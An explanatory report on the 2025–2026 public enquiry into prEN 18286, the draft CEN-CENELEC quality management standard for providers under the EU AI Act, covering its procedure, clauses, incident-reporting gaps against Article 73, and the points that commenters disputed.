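# The 2025 public enquiry on prEN 18286, the first draft standard for the EU AI Act

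## Why the draft was written and how a public enquiry works

prEN 18286 was a draft European standard on quality management for organisations that provide artificial intelligence in the European Union. A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation makes sure its products meet set requirements, and the EU's AI Act obliges providers of certain AI systems to have one. The draft came from JTC 21, the joint committee on artificial intelligence of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The letters "prEN" mark a text at the stage of public enquiry, when those national bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. For prEN 18286 that stage ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The finished standard, EN 18286:2026, followed in summer 2026,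 and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act.

### What Article 17 requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies the EU's product safety model to AI, under which a system has to comply with the rules before it goes on the market. The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in one of the Act's listed uses or regulated products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system on matters such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy, while Article 17 covers the organisation that provides it.

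Under Article 17, a provider of high-risk AI needs a written strategy for complying with the Act, and procedures for design, quality control and testing before, during and after development. It must also manage its data from collection to retention, run the risk management system that Article 9 requires, monitor its systems once they are in use and report serious incidents. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, gives the full list, which also includes record-keeping, communication with authorities and customers, security of supply, and a statement of the responsibilities of management and staff. The effort may be proportionate to the provider's size. A company that already runs a quality system under other EU law, such as a maker of medical devices, may add the new requirements to that system.

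Providers of most high-risk AI carry out their own conformity assessment, the check required before a product reaches the market. As part of it, they check whether their quality management system (QMS) meets Article 17. For some biometric systems, an outside inspection body, called a "notified body", examines the QMS instead. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS expects authorities to turn first to the QMS records whenever questions arise.

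Yet the article gives little detail. For instance, it requires a provider to specify how often it will test but does not set a frequency. As is usual in EU product law, legislators set the required result and leave standards bodies to supply a method, which those bodies can revise without changing the law. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request to support EU law. Following it is voluntary, but a provider that does not must work out its own proof of compliance, which an assessor must then judge from scratch.

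Anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but only once the Commission has cited it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity puts the burden on public authorities to disprove compliance. Authorities can still question whether a provider complies and show that it does not. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which providers must apply unless they can justify an equivalent solution.

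### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, when the Act was still a proposal. The final law differed from the proposal, and in September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission therefore issued a new request, C(2025) 3871, on 23 June 2025. Standards catalogues list the two requests as M/593 and M/613.

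M/613 legally replaced M/593. Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals the earlier decision, though the list of requested standards stayed the same. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *M/613* both describe M/613 as an amendment. The blog post by adamleonsmith dates the amendment to 14 January 2025, but that is the date on the notification of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, five months before the decision was adopted.

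The sources give different deadlines. Slides by the JTC 21 secretariat, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give April 2025 for the first request and August 2026 for the second. The text of the second request gives 31 August 2025 for both the standards and the final report on them. That left the committee ten weeks, and it missed the date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026. They were under pressure because the high-risk requirements were then due to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a later regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements.

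Quality management is the ninth of ten areas in the request, and the standard had to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 17. The Commission also wanted no separate standard on technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, and looked to the quality management standard in particular to cover it. The request allows the committee to build on international standards only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. An obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from December 2023, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act. JTC 21 approved a work item for its own European text in October 2024, 17 months after the first request.

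In its request, the European Commission restates the Act's rule on presumption of conformity but mentions only Articles 9 to 15. That range leaves out Article 17, the article the draft is meant to support. This may be why adamleonsmith wrote that the cited standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

### The committee ballot of June 2025

Before a draft goes to the public, the committee's own members review it. Working Group 2 of JTC 21, which wrote prEN 18286, put it to an internal ballot in June 2025 together with a draft on risk management. The September issue of *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported more than 1,100 comments on prEN 18286 and more than 1,300 on the risk management draft. It is hard to conclude much from these totals, since a comment can be anything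 from a spelling correction to a demand to delete a clause.

The content of the comments is mostly unknown because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that an ETUC task force met on 13 June and submitted a consolidated set of comments, but it does not describe them. In September, ETUC's newsletter described the draft as covering organizations that provide "high-risk AI systems", but the scope in the October text does not include the words "high-risk". It is not on record whether a comment led to that change or the newsletter was only paraphrasing. The working group spent the late summer resolving comments and agreed the text unanimously on 14 October 2025.

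### From enquiry to citation

JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but prEN 18286 went through CEN's enquiry, so CEN's voting rules applied. CEN's procedure page describes the usual steps. The committee's chair and secretary send the draft to the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre, the central secretariat, which takes up to five weeks to edit it. National bodies then have about eight weeks to prepare for the enquiry and translate the text, so that it is available in English, French and German. The Management Centre then sends the draft to all CEN members and opens the ballot. The Commission and some partner organisations also receive the draft.

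Members have 12 weeks to vote and comment. They can approve, disapprove or abstain, but they cannot attach conditions to their vote, and they must justify a "no". CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* advises a member with technical objections to vote "yes" only if it could accept the text without the committee acting on any of them.

Only national bodies vote on a draft. According to *How are standards drafted*, a guide from the small-business association SBS, anyone with an interest may comment, and the national bodies collate the comments. A company in Lyon, for example, would write to the French body, AFNOR, which then decides what to include in the French position. Organisations with partner or liaison status can comment directly. JTC 21 had 17 of them at the time, including ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. ETUC, ANEC and the environmental group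 ECOS may also submit a formal opinion on a draft.

To pass, a draft must clear two thresholds, which the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) set out:

- at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour;
- the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries that voted.

Abstentions are excluded from both the member count and the population count. If all 34 members voted, at least 19 would have to approve, but the votes of 19 small countries would not meet the population threshold. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for its "Blue-type" members, broadly the bodies from EU and EEA countries. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the double count to a change in EU law. If the Blue-type members approve, the draft passes regardless of the full count. If they reject it but the full membership approves,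 the matter goes to discussion, and as a last resort the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

One business day after the ballot closes, the Management Centre compiles a voting report and sends it out with all the comments. The committee must then decide on every comment, including those from countries that voted in favour, and record each decision in a table. It may leave this work to a working group but must approve the result. Normally the text then goes to a formal vote, though the committee can hold a second enquiry first. It can also skip the formal vote and publish at once, provided the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes.

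In mid-October 2025, two weeks before this enquiry opened, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry vote was positive, a draft could go straight to publication, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The November issue of ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some experts in the working groups had raised concerns about the decisions. People therefore commented on prEN 18286 without knowing whether their comments could still change the first edition. The draft did eventually go to a formal vote.

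Drafts also undergo a HAS assessment alongside the votes, in which a consultant working for the Commission reviews whether a draft meets the request and can be cited. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* provides for reviews before the enquiry, at enquiry and before the formal vote, each normally taking 35 days. The consultant can find the draft compliant, non-compliant, or compliant on condition that the committee settles a problem with the dates of other standards to which the draft refers. Consultants may explain their findings but may not help with the drafting. A negative finding does not hold up the enquiry, but it does hold up the formal vote. The committee then has to repair the text or challenge the finding, and if neither works, the draft may lose its link to the Act or be dropped. The Commission makes the final decision on citation. According to the December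 2025 issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, Commission officials confirmed that every requested AI standard would have a HAS assessment before its enquiry, but prEN 18286 was already out for comment by then.

The formal vote lasts eight weeks and uses the same thresholds. The text is then a final draft, called an FprEN, and nobody may change it afterwards except to correct obvious editorial errors or in rare cases. If it passes, CEN publishes it as an EN, and national bodies normally have six months to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Citation by the Commission is a separate step, which for this standard came on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

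### Three closing dates

The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the planned date of 10 September listed in the catalogue record, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. It closed on 22 January 2026, according to both adamleonsmith and ETUC. It therefore lasted exactly 12 weeks, which fits the rules.

CMS gave a different end date for the enquiry, 27 December 2025, without explaining why. This was most likely a national deadline, since a standards body stops taking comments early to leave time to sort them and agree a position before it votes. CMS also says that the national bodies vote after the window closes, which would be true of a national comment period but is not true of the CEN enquiry.

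The other date, 20 April 2026, is when the German comment period closed. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the draft in German and English on 20 February 2026, a month after the European vote had closed. Late translation probably explains the delay. The enquiry started only 16 days after the working group's agreement, while the normal timetable allows about three months for editing and translation, and CEN's procedure lets late translations follow when they are ready. Comments sent to DIN came too late to affect the enquiry vote and could at best inform the German position on the final draft.

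### In what sense it was first

CMS correctly describes prEN 18286 as the first of the Commission's requested standards to reach the enquiry stage. Another JTC 21 draft, prEN 18274 on the competence of professional AI ethicists, went to enquiry earlier, on 18 September 2025, but it was never part of the Commission's request.

The draft that came closest to reaching enquiry first was prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on the logging of events by AI systems, which covers one of the ten items. Its drafters had reached consensus earlier, and ISO, the international standards organisation that led the project, registered the draft on 17 September 2025. The draft then had to be translated, and its ballot was due to open only on 18 November, 19 days after the enquiry on the QMS draft opened.

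## What the draft required and the case for it

The Greek standards body, ELOT, posted the full enquiry text of prEN 18286 on its website. It has ten clauses, four annexes of guidance and Annex ZA, a table that matches the clauses to the articles of the Act. As in other European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. In this copy, the heading numbers are wrong from clause 3 on, although they are correct in the table of contents, and the risk management standard, prEN 18228, appears in one place as 18288.

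### Quality as compliance with the law

The drafters argue in the introduction that, because the Act treats AI systems as products, a quality system for the Act has to produce compliant products. They redefined "quality" to match. ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard behind the general quality standard ISO 9001, defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. In clause 3.1.19 the drafters removed "degree" and "inherent" and added "regulatory", so quality became the set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

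The ISO definition allows degrees of quality, whereas under the draft's definition a product either meets the law or does not. The draft's definition also leaves out customers' wishes, so a hiring tool that recruiters love but that discriminates against applicants would fail on quality. The blogger adamleonsmith remarked that this surprises people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems. Makers of medical devices already know such systems, and the drafters named the medical device standard, ISO 13485, as an example of an existing system that could absorb the new requirements.

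The definition creates a difficulty for providers outside the high-risk category. The draft covers providers of any AI system, but Article 17 binds only providers of high-risk ones. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards and certification body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) warned that "quality" means almost nothing for other providers unless they declare which requirements they are measuring themselves against.

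The drafters also tied the QMS to particular products. Clause 4.3 requires a provider to determine which AI systems its QMS covers and where the boundaries lie. Naderi and colleagues write that an assessment under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, whereas one under EN 18286 checks whether each AI system in a defined set complies with the Act throughout its life.

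Finally, the draft does not let the provider choose which controls to apply. ISO/IEC 42001 has a list of controls from which an organisation selects, but according to adamleonsmith, a standard like prEN 18286 may not leave such decisions to the provider. If a provider could drop a control and still conform, its conformity would be weak evidence that it complied with the law.

But the drafters left providers much choice in how to meet each requirement. Clause 8.4.2, for example, leaves the frequency of validation to the provider, much as Article 17 does. Providers also set their own pass marks, so two companies could both conform despite having quite different limits on error. This would be hard to avoid in a standard that covers both fall detectors and recruitment software, and the drafters expected other standards, such as prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, to supply some of the detail.

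### Why ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 were not enough

According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the QMS that the Act requires. Naderi and colleagues compared ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 in more detail. They found nothing in either standard on a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, on reporting serious incidents, or on communication with authorities and notified bodies. For design and testing, ISO 9001 has only generic rules on making products, while ISO/IEC 42001 has process requirements with selectable controls. ISO/IEC 42001 treats data management in the same way. It also covers evaluating an organisation's performance, which is not the same as monitoring a product after sale.

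BSI sells certification to these standards, so it has an interest in finding them distinct, but the draft's own comparison tables also support that finding. They show no counterpart in either ISO standard for clause 4.4, on compliance strategy, or clause 9, on operation and control. The tables overstate the difference for clause 9, because part of clause 9.6, on correcting failures, is identical to text in ISO/IEC 42001, according to a note in that clause.

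In the general management clauses, the drafters adapted passages on leadership, policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and Naderi and colleagues rated the overlap there as high. A company that already runs an ISO/IEC 42001 system would keep most of its management structure and add the controls for each product. CMS similarly expected most organisations to adapt their systems rather than rebuild them.

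### From strategy to testing

Clause 4.4 requires a written strategy for complying with the Act. It has to cover the QMS itself, data management, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and the "essential requirements", which are the Act's requirements for the AI system, from risk management to cybersecurity. For each essential requirement the provider chooses one or more of four approaches:

- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited;
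- common specifications that the Commission has adopted;
- other standards;
- other technical specifications or solutions, including the provider's own.

CMS read this as giving priority to the first two options. The clause does not rank the options, but the other two require more work. A provider that uses either of them must record which essential requirements are not fully covered by harmonised standards or common specifications, justify its own measures and provide evidence that those measures meet every requirement. The same applies where a harmonised standard covers a requirement only in part. Providers could not use the first option during the enquiry, because the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the Act.

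Clause 5 requires top management to set the quality policy, provide resources and build the QMS into the company's normal processes. One specific role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. A company may outsource tasks but stays responsible for them. Under clause 4.5, it must also keep QMS documentation that is common to all the systems covered and that auditors can use.

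Clause 8.3 sets out the central step in development. The provider states the system's intended purpose and then translates the law into "AI system requirements", explicit features that engineers can design and test. These must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another, and the provider must review them before the system goes on the market.

Clause 8.4 requires verification, which checks whether the system meets its specifications, and validation, which checks whether it is fit for its intended purpose. A system can pass every specified test and still be unfit for that purpose. Both checks need documented plans with numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting a result. Validation takes place during and after development, and the provider must complete it before the system goes on the market or into service.

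Clause 8.5, on data, repeats the list in Article 17, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention. It adds processes for planning and preparing data, and a mechanism for destroying or archiving data when a system is retired. The draft leaves some other matters optional, including consultation with affected people, environmental measures and an internal channel for raising concerns.

### Suppliers, changes and monitoring

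Many providers buy in models, data or testing services. Clause 9.2 requires them to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor the suppliers' performance and keep whatever is supplied under the control of the QMS. Providers must also verify what they receive. The draft recommends, but does not require, that they tell suppliers their expectations, for example on security and known vulnerabilities.

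Clause 9.3 deals with changes to a system after release. The important ones are "substantial modifications", which the original conformity assessment did not foresee and which affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Providers must have procedures for spotting and reviewing changes, including unintended ones.

Some AI systems keep learning and changing in use. For these, clause 9.3.4 describes "pre-determined changes", which the provider plans and tests in advance as part of the conformity assessment. The documentation can include the expected change in performance, the test limits, the update procedure and the combined effect of several changes. Nearly all of this is worded with "can", so providers get a useful outline of what to prepare but almost no firm requirements.

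Clause 9.4 requires post-market monitoring from a system's release until it is no longer in use. Providers must actively gather information from deployers (the organisations that use the system), logs and authorities, as well as complaints, and track whether their risk measures work. If a provider cannot observe the system itself, its instructions for use must include any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk.

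### Incident reports and Article 73

Both the Act and the draft define a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The time limits for reporting one in clause 9.5 of the draft differ from those in the Act, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

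| | Draft, clause 9.5 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate limit, so 15 days | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Start of the time limit | Not stated | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| Investigations that alter the system | No rule | Inform the authorities first if the change could affect later evaluation of the causes |

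The most serious gap is that a provider following the draft's time limits exactly could report a widespread infringement 13 days late. A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states.

The draft also does not state when the reporting period starts. It requires a report once the provider has established a causal link to the AI system or considers one reasonably plausible, so a reader could easily conclude that the days run from that point. Under the Act they run from awareness of the incident, so a slow investigation does not extend the deadline.

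Other parts of the draft partly address these problems. Providers must identify the law that applies to them, and clause 9.5.2 recommends processes for meeting "any applicable regulatory timescales", so a careful compliance officer would find the two-day limit. But a harmonised standard is meant to spare providers that kind of cross-checking.

### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

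The company, figures and events in this example are invented. A small Irish firm sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers in France, Spain and Poland. Annex III of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission treats such a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override its results.

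The firm defines the intended purpose as ranking applicants for office jobs, with a recruiter making the final decision (8.3.1). It identifies the relevant law (4.2), writes its compliance strategy (4.4), and makes its head of product accountable for risk management (5.3).

The risk analysis (8.1) suggests that the software may mark down people with career breaks, many of them women. The firm therefore sets a system requirement (8.3.2) that shortlisting rates for equally qualified women and men differ by no more than three percentage points. Neither the Act nor the draft contains such a figure, so the firm has to choose one and defend it.

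Its engineers verify the software against that limit, using CVs that were not used in training (8.4.1). They then validate it with recruiters who follow the instructions for use (8.4.2). Validation may show, for instance, that recruiters look only at the first five names, in which case a test based on the top twenty was the wrong one. The firm also documents where its training CVs came from and who labelled them (8.5). An outside supplier provides the language model that extracts skills from the CVs, so the firm sets acceptance tests for the model (9.2).

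The firm plans to retrain the software every month and describes this in advance as a pre-determined change (9.3.4). A customer also asks to use the software to choose staff for promotion, which would alter its intended purpose and so count as a substantial modification.

The firm cannot see whom employers shortlist, so its instructions require employers to report the figures (9.4.6). In one month's figures, after an update from the supplier, the gap between women and men rises to 12 points in all three countries. The firm investigates and finds a plausible link to its software.

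The firm now has to decide whether to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of gender. If the firm's case qualifies, clause 9.5 of the draft standard gives it 15 days to report. The Act may give it only two, because the same practice is occurring in three member states at once. The shorter deadline is uncertain because the infringement must also harm "collective interests", which the guidance illustrates with public health, the environment and democratic institutions. The safest course is to send an incomplete report within two days and complete it later, which both the Act and the draft standard allow.

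The engineers will want to reverse the update immediately. Clause 9.6 requires the firm to control and correct the problem, and the draft does not warn it to preserve evidence. But the European Commission lists software updates and altered log files among the changes to consider when deciding whether a provider must first inform the authorities. The firm would do better to ask employers to suspend use, for which clause 9.5.2 requires a procedure, and to notify the authorities before it changes the software.

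A firm like this has time to prepare. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

### What Annex ZA claimed to cover

A provider that met the standard would get a presumption of conformity only for the parts of the Act that the table in Annex ZA matches to the standard's clauses. According to the draft's table, those parts were every element of Article 17(1), from (a) to (m), Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation.

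The table omits several clauses, including clause 6 on planning, clause 9.6 on correcting failures and clause 10 on reviewing the QMS. A provider would have to follow them to conform to the whole standard, but on a literal reading they add nothing to the presumption.

The table's presumption of conformity covers "essential requirements", which the draft elsewhere defines as those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The table lists Article 17, but that article is in Section 3, so only the entry for Article 11 fits the definition. The Commission's request had also left Article 17 out of its wording on the presumption.

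The table matched Article 17(1)(i), on incident reporting, to clause 9.5 without reservation. This overstated the draft's coverage, because Article 17(1)(i) requires procedures "in accordance with Article 73" and the draft omitted the two-day limit. Article 73 itself is not in the table, so a provider that reported late would have no presumption of conformity.

The entry for Article 17(1)(g), on risk management, was conditional on the provider using a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Clause 8.1 notes that prEN 18228 "can be used", in whole or in part, but does not itself explain how to build such a system. Because prEN 18228 was still unfinished, providers would have to wait for it or prove compliance with Article 9 in some other way. This resulted from the drafters' deliberate choice to avoid binding references to other standards in order to keep implementation flexible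 (Smith, *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*). That choice also allowed the QMS standard to go ahead without waiting for the others.

The table lists Article 17(2), on proportionality to the provider's size, as "Not covered". The drafters wrote in the introduction that implementation could take size into account, and adamleonsmith said there had been some effort to avoid requirements unsuitable for small companies. But the draft has no separate requirements for them. Where it allows proportionality, as in supplier selection and monitoring, this mostly depends on the risk of the system.

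A small provider could still rely on Article 17(2) directly, because a standard cannot remove a right that the law gives. But its scaled-down version would not be presumed adequate, and the provider would have to persuade an assessor that it was. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, and the current text of Article 17(2), on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, specifically mentions small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and small mid-cap companies.

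## Who commented and what they disputed

### What the public record contains

After an enquiry, CEN sends the compiled comments to its members, its partner organisations and the Commission, but not to the public. One of the few public records of the comments on prEN 18286 is a counter on *BS EN 18286*, the web page where the British standards body BSI collected them. It showed 23 comments in December 2025 and 27 in late January 2026. People who had trouble with the page could email their comments, so the counter may have missed some. The total is still very small compared with the more than 1,100 comments that committee members made on the earlier draft in June. Other countries may have received more comments than Britain, but most of the detailed criticism probably came from people already involved in the work.

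The secrecy comes from CEN and CENELEC's rules, which the European Commission summarised in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Participants who use what they learned in meetings may not reveal other people's names or affiliations without consent. But contributors may keep using their own material if this does not harm the joint work, so a trade association could probably have published the comments it sent in. No organisation appears to have done so for prEN 18286.

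Many organisations were in a position to comment. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, during the enquiry. ETUC lists ANEC, SBS, Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and the non-profit ForHumanity among those present. ETUC (2025) wrote of its June comments that it wanted the final standards to reflect workers' needs and "uphold strong safeguards". According to ETUC, ANEC presented a checklist in October 2025 for judging whether AI standards protect consumers and fundamental rights. Neither statement identifies a clause of prEN 18286 that the organisation wanted to change.

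The European Commission had also reviewed the AI drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials taking part. The Commission reports that they found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. It does not say which drafts had which problems. Working Group 2 revised its text several months later, but questions about scope and the fit with other standards remained in the October version.

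Readers therefore have to find the disputed points mainly in the draft itself, and they usually cannot link them to a named commenter.

### Consultation, the environment and a channel for concerns

For anyone who represents affected people, the draft's most obvious weakness was its use of "should" and "can". Under clauses 8.3.1.2 and 8.4.2.2, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, first when it defines the system's purpose and again at validation. A provider can consider consulting them, decide against it, and still fully follow the recommendation.

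Annex A, which is entirely guidance, describes what a good consultation would involve. The provider sets aside staff and money, identifies the groups that the system could harm, and decides what it wants to learn from them. It then chooses a method that people can take part in and explains the system well enough for them to comment. Afterwards it documents the results and reports back. The consultation should start before design work does. If the provider cannot reach affected people directly, it can turn to independent experts or human rights organisations.

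The example under clause 8.4.2.2 goes further than the clause by calling it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage workers. The example is also the best argument for a binding rule, because a provider can test only for harms that someone has thought of, and applicants or trade unions may think of some that engineers and recruiters miss.

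One argument against requiring consultation with affected people is that Article 17, which lists what a QMS must contain, does not include it. If the standard had made consultation compulsory, providers would have had to do more to earn the presumption of conformity than to comply with the law. A duty to consult is also hard to audit, since an assessor would have to decide how many people are enough and whether they represent the rest. Under the checklist the Commission uses to assess standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

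The draft contained some firm duties towards affected people, but mostly for the period after release. Clause 9.4.3 required post-market monitoring to draw on their feedback, and clause 8.7.2 required the instructions for use to include, where applicable, measures that let them contribute to that monitoring. During development, when the design is easiest to change, clause 8.2.3 required a provider only to consider whether it needed to involve them.

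Clause 8.6 recommends, but does not require, processes to identify and reduce a system's environmental impacts. But the draft defines harm to include damage to the environment, and clause 9.5 requires providers to report serious environmental harm. A provider could therefore have to report damage without having been required to check for it. In the drafters' defence, the Act's essential requirements, as clause 4.4.2 lists them, do not include environmental protection. JTC 21 had also approved a separate project on measuring the environmental impact of AI, though only as guidelines.

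This clause may have had few advocates in the committee. A representative of the environmental group ECOS followed the work, but the European Commission describes ECOS as less active on AI and apparently not involved in the technical discussions.

Clause 10.2.1.3 is weaker still, stating only that a provider "can" set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system. It recommends features for this optional process, including confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. Employees are often the first to learn that a test went badly or that a manager ignored a warning, so a provider whose QMS lacks such a process may miss its best source of information. But Article 17 does not mention one, and a firm with four employees could hardly keep reports anonymous.

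### Which providers the draft was for

The draft's scope went beyond Article 17 to include providers outside the high-risk category, so CMS read it as applying to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, regardless of the provider's size or location. This is a fair reading of the text, but it could mislead a business into thinking it had to comply.

A broad scope has practical advantages. Many companies sell both high-risk and other systems and would rather run one QMS than two. A system can also become high-risk when its provider adds a new intended purpose, and a provider already following the standard would then have less to change. Under Clause 4.2, each provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its systems, which should mean less work for those with fewer obligations.

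Other clauses are less flexible. Under clause 8.3.2.1, the requirements for every AI system "shall include" accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency, human oversight, data governance and record-keeping, which is close to the Act's own list for high-risk systems. The maker of a spam filter who wanted to conform would have to write requirements under each heading, though the words "according to the intended purpose" would allow short ones. If large customers began to ask for the standard in contracts, the maker might have little choice but to conform.

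Someone probably raised this problem. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the published standard is "primarily intended" for organisations that provide high-risk systems. However, by November 2025 the committee had approved similar wording, without the words "high-risk", for its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so it may have made part of the change simply to align the two texts.

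### Small firms and existing quality systems

The drafters had very small providers in mind. They defined an organisation to include sole traders and added a note that the only person in a one-person organisation is its top management. Taken literally, clause 5.3.1 would then make a sole trader responsible for reporting to themselves on how well the QMS performs.

The main difficulty for a small firm is that much of the cost of a QMS is fixed. Whether it sells one system or fifty, the firm needs a compliance strategy, a quality policy, criteria for suppliers, and procedures for changes, incidents and reviews. Large providers can spread that cost over many products. The introduction allows for a provider's size, but the provider must still keep the rigour and level of protection that the law requires.

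That condition is justified because a biased hiring tool harms the applicants it rejects just as much when its maker has only five employees. Small businesses were also well placed to argue their case, since SBS held the convenorship of Working Group 2, according to the European Commission. However, a convenor leads the group to agreement and has no power to write in exemptions.

Companies with an existing quality system could build the new requirements into it. The draft suggested this for medical devices, and CMS suggested it for the car industry, but CMS noted that companies would have to update their systems to include all the controls in the new standard.

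The draft gave device makers little help with that update. The comparison tables in ELOT's copy of the draft cover ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 but not ISO 13485, the medical device standard, so each company would have to draw up its own comparison and defend it to an assessor. Some vocabulary would be familiar, since the drafters took their definition of "risk control" from an international guide for medical device standards. But risk in the draft also includes interference with fundamental rights, so a company whose files mainly cover patient safety would have to extend them.

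A table for every sector would have lengthened the standard, and the drafters would have had to revise it whenever a sector standard changed. But one table for medical devices would have saved many companies from repeating the same work. No medical device association or notified body is on record as commenting on this point.

### Dependence on the unfinished risk management standard

Commenters also had to judge a text that relied on documents they could not yet read, the most important being prEN 18228, on risk management. The drafters had avoided binding references to other standards, but prEN 18286 still took seven definitions from prEN 18228, including those of "harm", "risk", "severity", "fundamental rights" and "affected person".

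The draft also pointed readers to particular parts of the other text:

- clause 8.4.2.1, on validation, refers to its subclause 5.2.4;
- clause 9.3.3, on changes to a system, refers to its subclause 5.2;
- clause 9.4.5, on new risks, refers to its subclause 5.6.

All three belong to clause 5 of prEN 18228, which describes the risk management process. ETUC reported in November 2025 that Working Group 2 had settled the requests to reconsider clauses 3 and 4 but was still working on those about clause 5. According to the December issue, more than 400 requests were under review. So the drafters were still arguing over clause 5 when the QMS enquiry opened.

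Commenters could not tell whether the references would still be correct, or whether "risk" would keep the same meaning. If prEN 18228, the risk management draft, changed a definition, a provider could end up with two standards for the same law that defined the same word differently. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, written while the QMS enquiry was open, expected the risk management draft to "follow soon". The enquiry on that draft ran until the end of July 2026. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from the Luxembourg government, lists EN 18286 as published and prEN 18228 as still under development.

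The other standards that Annex B describes as companions were not ready either. The enquiry on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was due to open on 23 January 2026, one day after the QMS enquiry closed. Drafters were rewriting the cybersecurity standard because the Commission had found it unfit for citation, and there were no working drafts yet on datasets and bias. Annex B also gives the number prEN 18284 to two documents, one on datasets and one on conformity assessment.

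Yet waiting would have further delayed standards that were already late, and a company can appoint responsible staff, set up supplier checks and plan its monitoring before it has a final method for risk analysis. These are reasonable grounds for publishing the QMS standard first, but weaker grounds for closing the comment period before anyone outside the committee had seen the definitions in their original context. A short second enquiry or a joint one would have fixed that problem but taken more time.

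### Who could read the draft

Access to prEN 18286 depended on where people looked. ELOT posted the whole text for free. NEN (2025), the Dutch standards body, required readers to log in with a free account to see the draft and comment on it. In Germany, DIN sold the English version as a 55-page PDF from €143.40. It issued this version on 7 November 2025, so German readers with good English could study the text during the European enquiry. The later edition with a German translation cost at least €149.80, according to DIN.

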